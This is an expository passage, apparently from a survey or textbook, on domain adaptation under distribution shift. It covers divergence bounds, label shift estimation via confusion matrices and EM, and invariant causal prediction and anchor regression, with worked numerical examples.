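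To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that attains λ. Wherever h errs on the target, either h* errs too or the two classifiers disagree, so R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*). Replacing Q by P in the last term changes it by at most D(P,Q). On the source, h and h* can disagree only where one of them errs, so P(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Redko and colleagues explain that the divergence can be estimated from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The classifier must assign an input to one distribution if two members of H agree on it and to the other if they disagree. If the best such classifier errs on 10% of a pool with equal numbers of inputs from both distributions, the divergence is 1 − 2 · 0.1 = 0.8. If it errs on half of them, the divergence is 0. Enlarging H never lowers the divergence, because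 there are more pairs to compare, and never raises λ.

Estimating λ is harder, because R_Q(h) depends on the target's labels. Under covariate shift with overlap, importance weighting could estimate R_Q(h) without those labels, but a direct estimate of the target risk would make the bound unnecessary. In other cases, anyone applying the bound has to assume that a single classifier in H can do well on both distributions.

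### Interleaved points

In this example, the inputs are 1,000 positions on a line, numbered 0 to 999. The source is uniform on the even positions, which all have the label 1, and the target is uniform on the odd positions, which all have the label 0. This is a mirror image of an example in the impossibility paper. H consists of thresholds, which assign 1 to everything left of some point and 0 to the rest.

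Covariate shift holds trivially because no position occurs in both distributions, so none can have two different labels. The divergence is also only 0.002. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, the numbers of even and odd positions in any interval differ by at most one, and each position has probability 1/500.

A learner with source data will choose a threshold to the right of position 998. This threshold makes no mistakes on the source but is wrong on at least 499 of the 500 target positions. Moving it left corrects some target positions but misclassifies equally many source positions, so no threshold does well on both distributions. λ is therefore 0.998, and the bound is 0 + 0.002 + 0.998 = 1, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1.

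Suppose instead that the odd positions have the label 1. Covariate shift still holds and the learner's data are the same as before, but λ is 0 and the same classifier errs on at most one target position in 500. The two possible targets have opposite labels, so any learner's error rates on them add up to 1. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee a low target error from covariate shift and a small divergence alone, however large the samples. Ben-David and colleagues prove this for every class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

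Adding a little overlap does not help much in practice. Suppose one source example in a million comes from an odd position and has the correct label. The source now covers the target, but a sample of 10,000 source examples has a 99% chance of containing no odd position, and the importance weight of an odd position is a million.

A similar problem arises in less contrived settings whenever the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples. The two samples will then rarely share an input, so covariate shift alone does not restrict the labels of the target sample. Any inference from one sample to the other therefore requires an assumption about how the labels of different inputs are related.

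### A good joint classifier is not enough

A small λ also does not guarantee success if the divergence is large. In one example, the source is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its labels are 1 below 0.85, 0 between 0.85 and 0.95, and 1 above 0.95. The target lies entirely above 0.95, at points that fall between the source's points. Because the two share no points, covariate shift again allows the target's labels to be all 0 or all 1.

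If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.85 misclassifies 5% of the source and none of the target, so λ is 0.05. If they are all 1, a threshold at 1 misclassifies 10% of the source and none of the target, so λ is 0.10. In either case, some classifier does fairly well on both distributions, but the learner cannot know which one. The table shows the classifier with the lowest source error in all four cases.

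| Target | Source error | Divergence | λ | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd positions, labels 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 | at most 0.002 |
| Odd positions, labels 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1 | at least 0.998 |
| Above 0.95, labels 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Above 0.95, labels 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1 |

Reweighting the source cannot resolve the ambiguity. If the learner chooses weights that make the source resemble the target, as measured by threshold classifiers, all the weight goes to the source examples above 0.95, which have the label 1. The learner then picks a threshold at 1. This reduces the target error from 100% to 0 if the target's labels are 1, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are 0. True importance weights would avoid this problem, but they do not exist without overlap.

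When the divergence and λ are both small, the bound guarantees that a classifier with a low source error also has a low target error. The proof does not assume that P(Y|X) is the same in both distributions, so Ben-David and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption redundant in this case. Suppose the source and target have the same input distribution and the same underlying threshold, but random errors affect 1% of the source's labels and 2% of the target's. P(Y|X) then differs at every input, which violates the covariate shift assumption. But the divergence is 0, λ is 3%, and the true threshold has a source error of 1%, so the bound limits its target error to 4%, and its actual target error is 2%.

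The covariate shift assumption is redundant only for guarantees of this kind, which describe the inputs by the divergence alone. Importance weighting still requires the assumption, and it can succeed even when the divergence is large if the source covers the target well enough.

### Overlap and smoothness

With overlap, the target error is at most M times the source error, where M is the largest importance weight, but this guarantee is useful only if the source error can get close to zero. If M = 5 and noisy labels or a hypothesis class that is too simple keep the source error at 10%, the guarantee only limits the target error to 50%, the error rate of random guessing between two labels.

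Overlap is also hard to satisfy for complex inputs. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of two hospitals with different X-ray equipment, where the probability that both produce nearly identical images is zero. One way to relax the requirement is to compare the probabilities of regions, such as boxes, instead of single inputs. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, showed that finite unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the ratio of these probabilities for suitable collections of regions.

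A source example then has to be informative about nearby target inputs, which requires the label rule to be smooth. Strict smoothness would require a gap between the classes everywhere. *Probabilistic Lipschitzness* allows exceptions. When the input determines the label, it requires that at most a share φ(L) of the inputs lie closer than 1/L to an input with the opposite label. If φ(10) = 0.02, at most 2% of inputs have an opposite-label neighbour within a distance of 0.1. The boundary between the classes must therefore run mostly through regions with little data.

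Under covariate shift, these two conditions justify a very simple method, which gives each target input the label of the nearest source example. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the guarantee for k inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With m source examples and any choice of L, the expected target error is at most

2 · (lowest possible target error) + φ(L) + 4 L M √k · m^(−1/(k+1)),

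where M is now the largest ratio of target to source probability over the regions. The last term shrinks slowly when there are many inputs. Halving it takes 4 times as much data for one input and 2^101 times as much for 100.

The interleaved points violate the smoothness condition at every useful scale. After rescaling, each position is 0.001 away from a position with the opposite label, so φ(L) = 1 for every L below 1,000. At finer scales, the overlap condition fails because a short enough interval around an odd position contains no source points.

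### How much unlabelled data is needed without smoothness

Suppose that the source covers the target well, and that the learner even knows a simple class containing a perfect classifier for the target. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the necessary amount of data can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Let N be that number, s the number of labelled source examples and t the number of unlabelled target inputs. For some class with a VC dimension of only 1, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if

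s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N ),

even if no importance weight exceeds 2. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, N is about 10^30. For ε = δ = 0.05, the learner then needs about 10^15 examples.

A small example shows where the square root comes from. Let the source be uniform over N inputs, with a random half labelled 1 and the rest labelled 0. The target is uniform over one of these halves. The learner knows that all target labels are the same, so it only has to choose between "always 1" and "always 0". A single target input that also appears in the labelled sample would reveal the correct choice. Without such a match, the target sample gives no information about which half it comes from. With s labelled source inputs and t unlabelled target inputs, the expected number of matches is st/N, which is less than 1/4 when s + t is below √N.

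The small importance weights do not help here, because the source labels are randomly scattered and no simple hypothesis class can fit them with low error.

Most of the required data can be unlabelled. When N is one million in the construction, 100 labelled source examples and 10,000 target inputs give one match on average. In some settings, Ben-David and Urner found algorithms that need about as many labels as ordinary learning, and the rest of their data can be unlabelled target inputs. Collecting 10^15 of these inputs would still be expensive, even though unlabelled inputs are often cheap.

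All these negative results concern worst cases. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to tasks that are hard but rare. They instead assume a probability distribution over tasks, each consisting of a source, a target and a label rule, and measure a learner's average error. The best learner gives each target input its most probable label given the data. For example, if the odd positions have the same label as the even ones in 99% of tasks, copying the neighbours' label has an average error of 1%. This makes learning look much more feasible, but the 99% has to come from experience with similar tasks, because the data from a single task cannot confirm it.

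### Making source and target look alike

The bound also suggests a way to adapt: find features in which source and target inputs look similar and the source is still easy to classify. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, developed this idea. An early application was a program that identifies parts of speech in a new kind of text. It described each word by its correlations with common words such as prepositions and determiners, which occur in every kind of text. Later methods train a neural network to compute the features, minimising the sum

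(source error) + α · (distance between the feature distributions of source and target),

where α sets the importance of the distance. Features with the same distribution in both are called *domain-invariant*.

The sum leaves out λ, which depends on the features. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example of what can go wrong. In a square centred on the origin, every point in the upper half has label 1 and every point in the lower half has label 0. The source is uniform on the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target is uniform on the other two. The learner may keep one of the two coordinates as its feature.

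Each coordinate has the same distribution in source and target, so both align perfectly. Either one also classifies the source perfectly, because the source points with label 1 are both the upper ones and the left ones. The sum is therefore 0 for both coordinates. The vertical coordinate also gives a perfect classifier for the target. The horizontal coordinate matches the source's upper left quarter with the target's lower left quarter, which has the opposite label, so its classifier is wrong on every target point.

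The bound accounts for this failure. Before the learner chooses a feature, the divergence is 1 and λ is 0. Keeping only the horizontal coordinate lowers the divergence to 0 but raises λ to 1, so the bound does not improve. Johansson and colleagues prove that restricting the classifiers to a fixed representation can never increase the divergence or decrease λ. During training, the learner can observe the decrease in the divergence but not the increase in λ.

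This can happen even when covariate shift holds for the original inputs, because it may not hold for the features. If several inputs have the same feature value z, then P(Y|z) is an average of P(Y|x) over those inputs, weighted by how common each one is, and these weights differ between source and target. In the square, every source point on the left has the label 1 and every target point on the left has the label 0, although the same rule assigns labels from both coordinates in source and target. P(Y|z) is guaranteed to be the same in source and target only if the features preserve all the information in the inputs, and such features cannot remove the differences between the distributions.

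Alignment can also do harm when the source already covers the target. In the example where 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients are old, a domain-invariant representation cannot preserve age, even if age matters for the diagnosis. Johansson and colleagues propose penalising only a lack of coverage, meaning target inputs where the source density is very low. In their examples, training on the source alone often did better than enforcing invariance.

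A difference in class frequencies makes perfect alignment incompatible with perfect classification. Suppose that half of the source photographs show dogs and the other half cats, while 80% of the target photographs show dogs. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them must answer "dog" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source answers "dog" half the time, so it mistakes at least 30% of the target photographs, all of them dogs, for cats. More generally, with domain-invariant features,

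R_P(h) + R_Q(h) ≥ |P(Y=1) − Q(Y=1)|

for every classifier h, because its error on each distribution is at least the gap between how often it predicts 1 and how often 1 is correct.

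## What if only the class frequencies change?

A difference in class frequencies rules out perfect alignment, but it is comparatively easy to correct if nothing else has changed. Under label shift, each class looks the same in source and target, so a learner with k classes only has to find the k class frequencies in the target. It can calculate them from how often a classifier predicts each class on unlabelled target data. The classifier may make many mistakes, provided its error rates for each class are known and stay the same. If a class starts to look different, those rates change, and the calculation gives a wrong answer that more target data will not correct.

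### One weight for each class

Under label shift, the importance weight of a source example with input x and label y is

q(x,y)/p(x,y) = q(y)P(x|y) / (p(y)P(x|y)) = q(y)/p(y) = w(y).

The input cancels out, so all examples of a class have the same weight. With two classes, a single unknown number determines both weights, because the frequencies add up to 1. Under covariate shift, an input made up of 100 yes-or-no values can require about 10^30 different weights. Overlap is also a much weaker requirement under label shift, because the source only needs to contain examples of every class that occurs in the target. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, therefore consider label shift the more tractable problem. But the learner has no target labels from which to count the class frequencies.

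### Solving for the frequencies

Lipton and colleagues get around this with a classifier f trained on source data. On held-out source examples, they measure how often f predicts class i when the true class is j. These rates form the *confusion matrix*. They then apply f to the unlabelled target inputs and record how often it predicts each class. The target frequencies Q(Y=j) are the solution of k linear equations, one for each predicted class i:

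Q(f(X)=i) = Σ_j P(f(X)=i | Y=j) · Q(Y=j).

The equations hold with the target's own error rates, Q(f(X)=i | Y=j), by the law of total probability. Under label shift, we can use the source's rates instead, because the prediction depends only on X, and X has the same distribution within each class in the source and the target.

For the clinic, let π be the prevalence in the later period. The test is positive for 80% of ill and 10% of healthy patients, and 31% of all results are positive, so 0.31 = 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) and

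π = (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.30.

Dividing the target frequencies by the source frequencies gives weights of 0.30/0.10 = 3 for ill patients and 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78 for healthy ones. The last step is to retrain the classifier on the weighted source examples.

A simpler approach reports the share of positive predictions as the prevalence. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this "classify and count" and treat it as a baseline that any serious method should beat. Its estimate for the later period, 31%, happens to be nearly right because the 60 missed cases and 70 false alarms per 1,000 patients almost cancel. For the earlier period it gives 17%, when the true prevalence is 10%.

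Epidemiologists had published a version of the linear equations by 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. Their paper added error bounds and showed that the method works for images and other high-dimensional inputs, since it only uses the classifier's predictions.

### How good the classifier has to be

The equations have a unique solution only if the confusion matrix is invertible. This means that no class produces the same pattern of predictions as some mixture of the other classes. With two classes, the true and false positive rates must differ.

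An accurate classifier can fail this condition. At 10% prevalence, the clinic's most accurate rule is to declare everyone healthy. Its true and false positive rates are then both 0, so its predictions contain no information about prevalence. Lipton and colleagues recommend using predicted probabilities in such cases. The probability of illness is 0.47 after a positive test and 0.02 after a negative one. These probabilities average 0.38 among ill patients and 0.07 among healthy ones, and solving the equations with these averages again gives a prevalence of 30%. Another remedy is to merge classes that the classifier cannot tell apart.

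A classifier that barely satisfies the condition gives very imprecise estimates. With 1,000 target patients, the share of positives has a standard error of √(0.31 · 0.69/1,000) = 0.015. Dividing by 0.80 − 0.10 gives the prevalence estimate a standard error of about 0.02. If the true and false positive rates were 0.55 and 0.45, the divisor would be 0.10 and the standard error about 0.16. A 95% confidence interval would then run from 0 to about 61%, and matching the better test's precision would take about 57 times as many patients.

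These figures treat the error rates as known. If the clinic estimates them from 1,000 source patients, only 100 of whom are ill, the better test's standard error rises from 0.02 to about 0.03. The error bound of Lipton and colleagues covers both sources of error. It depends on the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to being non-invertible. This value is 0.077 for the better test, 0.014 for the weaker test and 0.1 for a perfect one. Halving it quadruples the bound on the squared error of the weights. The clinic can estimate the singular value from source data alone and use it to help choose between classifiers.

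Sampling noise can make a weight negative. If only 8% of a small target sample tests positive, the formula gives a prevalence of −3%. Training with a negative weight would reward mistakes, so Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with 0. They also leave all weights at 1 if the matrix is too close to non-invertible.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues instead shrink the estimated change. They penalise large deviations of the weights from 1 when solving the equations, and then apply only a fraction λ of the deviation that remains:

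w(y) = 1 + λ · (estimated deviation for class y).

With λ = 1/2, the clinic's weights of 3 and 0.78 become 2 and 0.89, which correspond to a prevalence of 20%. These partial weights introduce a bias but reduce the effect of a bad estimate. In Azizzadenesheli and colleagues' experiments on images of digits and everyday objects, partial weights improved accuracy by at least 10% over both full weighting and no weighting when there were few target examples.

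### Correcting the output instead of retraining

Retraining is often unnecessary, and it may have little effect on large neural networks because the influence of the weights fades during training. If the classifier outputs probabilities, Bayes' rule can correct them directly:

Q(y|x) = w(y)P(y|x) / Σ_j w(j)P(j|x).

For a patient with a positive test, the correction gives 3 · 0.47 / (3 · 0.47 + 0.78 · 0.53) = 0.77, which matches the original table.

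Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), tested this correction on three medical datasets. They trained small neural networks on equal numbers from both classes, then removed cases from the test data until one class made up 20%, so label shift held by construction. They estimated the new frequency from the confusion matrix and by expectation-maximisation (EM), explained below.

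| Dataset | Estimated frequency, confusion matrix | Estimated frequency, EM | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected with EM | Accuracy, corrected with true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 31.3% | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 26.2% | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 21.5% | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The correction recovered much of the lost accuracy even though the estimated frequencies were off by up to 5 percentage points. In a simulation where the frequencies had not changed, the correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend correcting only after a statistical test has found a change in the frequencies.

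### Maximum likelihood

EM looks for the class frequencies that make the observed target inputs most probable. Under label shift, the target density of an input x is

q(x) = Σ_y q(y)P(x|y) = p(x) · Σ_y w(y)P(y|x).

Since p(x) does not depend on the unknown frequencies, we need only choose w to maximise the sum of log Σ_y w(y)P(y|x), taken over the target inputs. This requires the classifier's probabilities P(y|x) but no model of how inputs are distributed within each class.

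EM starts from the source frequencies. It repeatedly corrects the classifier's probabilities by Bayes' rule with the current frequencies, then takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new frequencies. In the clinic, the estimated prevalence goes from 10% to 16%, 22%, 25% and 28%, and eventually settles at 30%. The value after one round, 16%, is the estimate under covariate shift, since that round averages the old probabilities over the new patients. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so every local maximum is a global one. This resolves Saerens and colleagues' concern that EM might stop at a local maximum that isn't global.

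The classifier's probabilities need to be *calibrated*, meaning that of the source patients given a 70% chance of illness, 70% should be ill. Suppose the clinic's classifier gives 60% instead of 47% after a positive test. EM then estimates the later prevalence as 34% instead of 30%, and even the earlier prevalence, where there is no shift, as 15% instead of 10%. The confusion-matrix method is unaffected if it uses only the positive and negative results.

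Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the network's raw scores by one constant, fitted on held-out source data. Alexandari and colleagues found that this left systematic errors in the average probability of each class. Adding a separate constant for each class removed most of these errors, and EM then did better than the confusion-matrix methods on several image datasets, including one of diabetic eye disease.

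*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Both methods choose the class frequencies that best reproduce the distribution of the classifier's outputs on the target. The confusion-matrix method first reduces each output to a single predicted class, so a patient with a 51% chance of illness counts the same as one with a 99% chance. This reduction is a coarse form of calibration, because each predicted class comes with its measured error rates. When Garg and colleagues gave maximum likelihood the same coarse information, it did no better than the confusion-matrix method. With finer calibrated probabilities, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

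The same pattern appears in the clinic if the test also distinguishes strong from weak positives. Suppose 60% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones test strongly positive, while the total positive rates remain 80% and 10%. With 1,000 target patients and a prevalence of 30%, using this distinction lowers the standard error only from 0.021 to 0.019. At a prevalence of 1%, the standard error falls from 0.014 to 0.007, because strong positives are then much better evidence of illness than positives in general.

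Calibration alone is not enough to estimate the target class frequencies. If 10% of source patients are ill, a classifier that gives every patient a 10% chance of illness is calibrated on the source, but its output would be the same whatever the target frequencies were. Garg and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood converges to the true frequencies if the classifier is calibrated and the confusion matrix of its predicted probabilities is invertible. If calibration is imperfect, their error bound has one term that shrinks as the number of target inputs grows and another, proportional to the calibration error, that does not.

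Later work has refined these two approaches. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, set out to build robust estimators and found that they coincide with the maximum likelihood estimators. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes the confusion matrix and EM as the dominant approaches, and reports that a new method consistently beat EM on two standard image datasets.

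### When a class changes its appearance

Suppose that a new strain of the disease lowers the test's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, while 30% of patients are ill and the false positive rate is still 10%. The share of positives is then 0.30 · 0.60 + 0.70 · 0.10 = 25%. The clinic, unaware of the new strain, calculates

(0.25 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 21%.

With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 25%, which excludes the true value. With 100,000 patients, it narrows to between 21% and 22%. The problem is not visible in the test results, because the old sensitivity would also produce 25% positives at a prevalence of 21%. EM gives the same answer. With richer inputs, comparing the reweighted source with the target can sometimes expose the error.

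The estimate can even move in the wrong direction. If prevalence rises from 10% to 13% while sensitivity falls to 60%, the estimate drops to 9%. If the false positive rate rises from 10% to 15% and nobody is ill, the clinic still estimates a prevalence of 7%.

Lipton and colleagues nevertheless recommend their method as one of the first things to try even when label shift does not hold. This can be good advice for making decisions. In the example with 30% prevalence, the wrong estimate of 21% still leads the clinic to trust the test. That is the best rule, with an error rate of 19%, compared with 30% for declaring everyone healthy. But the corrected probabilities are misleading, because the clinic would tell patients who test negative that their risk is 6% when it is 16%.

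Experiments on more complex data also give mixed results. *RLSbench* (2023), a large comparison of methods when the appearance of the classes changes along with their frequencies, found that correcting predictions with estimated frequencies gave significant gains. The accuracy of these estimates depended on how the classes had changed, and predictions remained worse than with the true frequencies. González and colleagues simulated several kinds of shift and found that no existing method for estimating frequencies was robust to all of them. Most of these methods had been tested only under label shift, and *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that other kinds of shift still receive much less attention.

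### Weaker versions of the assumption

If the appearance of each class changes only slightly, the error is limited. Suppose the distribution of X within each class moves by a total variation distance of at most ε. The share of positives then differs by at most ε from what label shift predicts, so the estimated prevalence is off by at most

ε / (true positive rate − false positive rate),

apart from sampling error. For ε = 0.02, this is about 3 percentage points for the clinic's test and 20 points for the weaker test with rates of 0.55 and 0.45. A better classifier therefore protects against small violations as well as sampling noise. The bound is useful only if there is some independent reason to believe that ε is small. Without such a limit, as *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) acknowledges of its own confidence regions for the weights, there is no formal guarantee once P(X|Y)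 changes.

Another option is to assume label shift only within known groups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows class frequencies to change differently depending on a variable Z, such as age, while P(X|Y,Z) stays the same. Suppose half of the patients are young and half are old, the test detects 60% of ill young patients and 90% of ill old ones, and the false positive rate is 10% in both groups. Prevalence then rises from 5% to 35% among the young and stays at 15% among the old. Most ill patients are now young, so the test's overall sensitivity falls and the ordinary label shift assumption no longer holds. Pooling the groups gives an estimated prevalence of 20% instead of the true 25%, while estimating each group separately gives the correct 35% and 15%.

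If the classes can change in arbitrary ways, Bayes' rule needs an additional factor for each class. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, derives the general correction, in which Q(y|x) is proportional to

(Q(x|y)/P(x|y)) · w(y) · P(y|x).

The label shift assumption sets the first ratio to 1. Without it, that ratio is an unknown function of the input for each class, and we lose the advantage of having only k unknowns.

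Tasche also examines a proposed compromise that includes covariate shift and label shift as special cases. It assumes only that the importance weight is a product u(x)·v(y) of a function of the input and a function of the label. He shows that unlabelled target data do not, in general, determine u and v. The clinic's data illustrate the problem, because they fit covariate shift and label shift equally well.

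## What if only some of the inputs keep a stable relation to the label?

Sometimes P(Y|X) changes only because a few of the inputs start to relate to the label differently. A learner can then try to predict from the others. This requires P(Y|S) to be the same in source and target for some subset or function S of the inputs, which is a weaker assumption than covariate shift. The direct causes of the label are the usual candidates for S. Predicting from S protects against large changes in the other inputs but lowers accuracy when those changes are small. In most comparisons on real data, models that use all inputs have done better.

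### Which inputs qualify

Suppose the data come from several *environments*, such as hospitals or years, each with its own distribution. The assumption is that, for some subset S of the inputs, the distribution of the label given S, P(Y|S), is the same in every environment, including the target. Covariate shift is the special case in which S contains every input. Domain-invariant features have the same P(S) across environments, rather than the same P(Y|S).

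*Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) explains why the direct causes of Y keep a stable relation to it. Suppose Y is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise. If the environments differ only in how the variables other than Y arise, the function and the noise distribution stay the same, and so does the distribution of Y given its direct causes. In general, S has to include all the direct causes, as the example of age and smoking showed.

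A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows what can go wrong with inputs that lack a stable relation to the label. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) recounts that the model learned from hospital patients that people with asthma were less likely to die. Their risk was lower because the hospital more often sent them straight to intensive care. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and its low risk estimate for asthmatics was dangerously wrong for patients not yet in hospital. If the data had recorded who received intensive care, the probability of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have been stable under changes in admission policy.

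An input can have a stable relation to the label without being a cause of it. A symptom that always relates to the disease in the same way is as safe to use for prediction as a stable cause. Not every causal relation is stable, either. Thams (2022), in *Causality and Distribution Shift*, calls the greater stability of causal relations an assumption, though an appealing one. For example, a drug may have roughly the same effect in two health care systems that prescribe it to very different patients.

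### A linear example

Let X₁ have variance 1, and let

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = gY + noise,

where both noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ could be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting illness, and X₂ a laboratory reading whose calibration g differs between hospitals. In the source, g = 1.

Least squares on both inputs gives the predictor (X₁ + X₂)/2. In a hospital with calibration g, its mean squared error is (g² − 3g + 3)/2. The best predictor from X₁ alone is X₁ itself, and its error is always 1, the variance of the noise in Y.

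| Calibration g in the target | Error with both inputs | Error with X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in the source) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 |

Changing the calibration g changes both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), so neither covariate shift nor label shift holds, but P(Y|X₁) does not change. Dropping X₂ doubles the error if g stays the same, and reduces it only if g falls below 0.38 or rises above 2.62.

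If g varies across targets with mean 1 and variance v, the average error with both inputs is 0.5 + v/2, so using X₁ alone gives a lower average error only if v exceeds 1. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) studied a model of this form in which g is random in every environment, including the training ones. They proved that least squares on the pooled training data has a larger average error than the stable predictor if g has mean zero. If the mean is not zero, least squares still has the larger error when g varies enough.

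Their main theorem states that, for linear models, the best predictor from S has the smallest possible maximum error over all targets with the same P(Y|S). In the example, one possible target has g = 0, where X₂ is pure noise and no predictor can have an error below 1. The best predictor from X₁ alone has an error of exactly 1 in every target, so no predictor has a lower maximum.

This guarantee covers every possible value of g. If the calibration is known to stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the predictor that uses both inputs has an error of at most 0.875, and X₁ alone is no longer the best choice. The guarantee also depends on P(Y|S) being the same in the target. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues emphasise that one cannot confirm this from the training data.

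### Protection against limited shifts

*Anchor regression*, a method by Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues, is a compromise for linear models. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, describe it as a balance between using all inputs and using only the causal ones. It requires an anchor, a variable that accounts for some of the shifts, such as which hospital a patient attended. Each prediction error then has two parts: the average error in that hospital and the patient's deviation from it. Anchor regression minimises

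(mean square of the deviations) + γ · (mean square of the hospital averages).

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ makes the predictor rely less on inputs whose averages differ between hospitals.

Suppose g is always 1, but half of the source hospitals add 1 to every reading X₂ and the other half subtract 1. Anchor regression then gives X₂ a coefficient of 1/(2 + γ) and X₁ a coefficient of (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). The table shows the error in a target hospital that shifts its readings by 1, 3 or 10.

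| Predictor | Coefficient of X₂ | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 | Shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 9) | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| X₁ alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting γ to 9 gives the lowest possible error for a shift of 3, which is three times the shift seen in the source. As γ grows, the coefficient of X₂ approaches zero. This agrees with a result that Subbaswamy and colleagues mention, that anchor regression reduces to a stable predictor if the averages can shift without limit. To choose γ, the user needs some idea of how large future shifts will be.

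### Searching for the direct causes

The discussion so far assumed that S was known. Peters and colleagues proposed *invariant causal prediction* (ICP) to find the direct causes of the label by comparing environments. For every subset of the inputs, ICP tests whether a single linear model, with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution, fits all environments. A simple version of the test fits the model to the pooled data and checks whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment. ICP returns only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

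The guarantee follows from this last step. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the full set of direct causes passes with at least 95% probability. Whenever it passes, it contains every input common to all passing subsets, so everything ICP returns is a direct cause. The guarantee requires that the environments do not act on Y directly and, in the basic version of ICP, that no hidden variables influence both Y and its causes. The user does not need to know which variables differ between the environments.

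But ICP may miss some or all of the causes. The next table shows what it returns in the linear example, given two environments and unlimited data.

| What differs between the environments | Subsets that pass | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four | none |
| g changes from 1 to −1 | the empty set, {X₁} | none |
| The variance of X₁ changes from 1 to 4 | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | X₁ |
| Both | {X₁} | X₁ |

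In the second row, the empty set passes because Y has the same distribution in both environments, so there is no evidence that any input is needed to explain it. Additional environments can rule out more subsets, so with unlimited data the output can only grow. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that in practice the output is often empty or contains only a few of the causes. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets.

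The third row shows the danger of choosing the most accurate subset that passes. {X₁, X₂} passes because g happens to be the same in both training environments, but a predictor that uses X₂ fails if g later becomes −1. ICP avoids this failure but also discards useful inputs. Suppose a third input, X₃ = Y + noise, has the same calibration in every environment. {X₁, X₃} is then stable and has an error of 0.5 in every environment, half that of X₁ alone. ICP still leaves out X₃ because {X₁} also passes.

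Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with measurements of gene activity in yeast, some taken after other genes had been switched off. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more after these interventions, so its distribution was not stable. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference between the two sets of measurements was no longer significant. This makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first, although a test that finds no difference does not prove there is none.

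### Learning stable features

Selecting inputs makes little sense for images, because a single pixel has no stable relation to what the image shows. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead learns a function φ that computes features from the input, together with a classifier f that uses them. It minimises

Σ_e R_e(f ∘ φ), subject to the condition that f minimises R_e(f′ ∘ φ) over all classifiers f′, for every training environment e.

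Here R_e is the risk in environment e, and f ∘ φ means applying φ first and then f. The condition excludes features that would require different classifiers in different environments.

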